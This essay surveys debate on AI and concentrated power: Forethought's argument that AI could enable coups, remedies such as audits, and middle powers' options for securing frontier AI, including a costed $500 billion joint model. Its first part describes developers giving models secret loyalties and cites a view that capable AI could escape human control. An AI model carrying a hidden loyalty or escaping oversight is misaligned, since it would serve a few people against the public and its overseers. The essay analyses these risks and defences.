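Someone who wants to seize a country by force has always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection by replacing soldiers and officials. It describes three ways a small group could gain an advantage:

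- A head of state or company could deploy AI that obeys one person instead of the law.
- Developers could give a model a secret loyalty, which it would keep after other organisations adopted it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A lab that keeps its best model to itself gives a few people exclusive access to AI that could help them seize power. State control could create the same danger inside a government that already has an army and police force. An open market gives similar tools to more people, including courts, journalists and rival companies that might expose a plot. But thousands of customers could still adopt the same model without knowing that it is secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought's remedies include outside audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid models to help with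 coups, and sharing powerful systems among several institutions.

One objection is that AI still can't occupy a parliament or arrest a judge, so plotters will need human soldiers until armies use large numbers of robots. But AI could help them disable communications or forge orders. Stratechery finds it more realistic that AI this capable would escape human control than that its owners would keep directing it. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* similarly criticised Drago and Laine for leaving out the risk of human extinction. If these critics are right, keeping control of the AI matters more than preventing coups.

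Sharing powerful AI more widely also gives criminals more chances to misuse it. Forethought proposes sharing it among institutions that can check one another, such as separate branches of government, rather than with everyone. That requires institutions independent enough to refuse an improper order.

A company and a government would pose different risks if either had sole control of advanced AI. Customers can leave a company if it has competitors, and a government can regulate it or break it up. Citizens can vote out a government if elections remain fair, but they can't easily switch to another one, and no higher authority can regulate it. A democratic government does have courts and a legislature to restrain it, while a company's founders may control most of the shareholder votes. The danger is greatest when the company and the government work together, because they then have no reason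 to restrain each other.

### Countries that only buy access

Most countries have no frontier lab, so they depend on decisions made elsewhere. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, India's finance minister called an emergency meeting about the risk to banks, and Germany's central bank asked for European access, as ORF Middle East reports. The White House soon blocked a plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to 120. A Singaporean minister told parliament that the government didn't have the model and shouldn't assume it would always get new models early.

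Buying access can still benefit a country. Suppose a Dutch insurer pays an American lab $2 million for AI that replaces $10 million of claims work. The insurer saves $8 million, which competition may pass on to its customers, while its workers lose $10 million in pay. The Netherlands gains overall if those workers find new jobs paying more than $2 million in total, and is poorer if they don't. Either way, the United States can tax any profit the lab makes.

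Poorer countries have more at stake. They have often caught up by combining foreign machines and know-how with local workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working if companies no longer need the workers. Someone in India might get excellent, cheap medical advice from AI while a nearby call centre closes.

Leicht's preferred strategy is for countries to offer data centres in exchange for access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, Leicht suggests that a country could provide a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. In return, a lab would promise to sell there whatever it sells to the American public. A gigawatt used only to serve customers could bring in about $60 billion a year, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of Anthropic's revenue per megawatt. With that much revenue at stake, the lab would have a strong reason to lobby Washington against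 cutting the country off.

Such a deal would not have prevented the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, since Americans lost the model too. Nor would it guarantee access to restricted security models. Leicht thinks countries would have to meet American security standards to get those. Deals with the US government can be less reliable than deals with labs. Britain's technology agreement ran into trouble when American negotiators raised food standards, and OpenAI then pulled back from a British data centre project, citing energy prices and copyright rules.

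Countries could also bargain together. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, proposes a coalition that pools its control of scarce supplies, including Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and Canadian energy. The Netherlands has gained little leverage from its machines so far, because the United States can retaliate over defence or trade. A coalition would be harder to pressure, but the United States could still offer one member a private deal to leave.

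Others recommend choosing a side. Chatham House describes an option in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that American allies should be ready to turn to China if Washington denies them the AI they need for their security. ORF Middle East warns that a buyer of Chinese open-weight models would swap one dependency for another. The buyer can inspect the weights but not the training data, and hidden flaws may remain. Countries that adopt these models widely could also face American pressure, as users of Huawei's telephone equipment did.

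### A $500 billion joint model

If access deals fail, a group of countries could build its own frontier model. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. The likeliest first members are the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join later. The costs are rough guesses:

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
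|---|---|
| 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Keeping public support, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented compute and existing supercomputers | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI agents to help with early research | 3 |

A private-style company would do the work, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it. Governments would pay in advance and couldn't take their money back if they left. In return they would own the company, much as European governments backed Airbus, and could later sell some of their shares. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model within about two years.

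The yearly cost of $125 billion is roughly half a percent of the founding members' combined output. They could afford that, but they might not be able to buy the American chips the project would depend on, because Washington would have little reason to supply a rival it couldn't control. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, which would also give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the project. But that would use up the coalition's best bargaining tool to protect a model that might fail.

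Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* doubts that any such coalition could match American spending. It forecasts that five American technology companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. Leicht replies that the project would need less compute because it would have few customers to serve at first. Having few customers would help with training, but it would also leave the company with few sales to pay for the next model. Leicht estimates that every six months of delay adds around $100 billion to the cost, and doesn't expect the project to happen.

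guywj argues that countries should try collective bargaining first, since it needs a similar coalition but costs far less. If it worked, they could save the $500 billion, and if it failed, they could use the same alliance to build the model. Carnegie's Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers have their best chance of leading in how well they adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

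Garicano and Saa-Requejo prefer a cheaper shared project that would publish an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. It would keep prices down and give members a fallback if they lost access to American models. Leicht objects that a second-best model is no help if power depends on having frontier models, and that countries can import models if access stays open. He also thinks the US government would dislike a project that undercut American labs within months and made every new ability available to criminals.

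A country that lost access to the best model for a year would still need to process insurance claims, teach students and run its tax office. An older model could do much of that work, even if it couldn't match the newest American systems in military research. A shared open model is therefore more useful for keeping ordinary services running than for gaining equal power.
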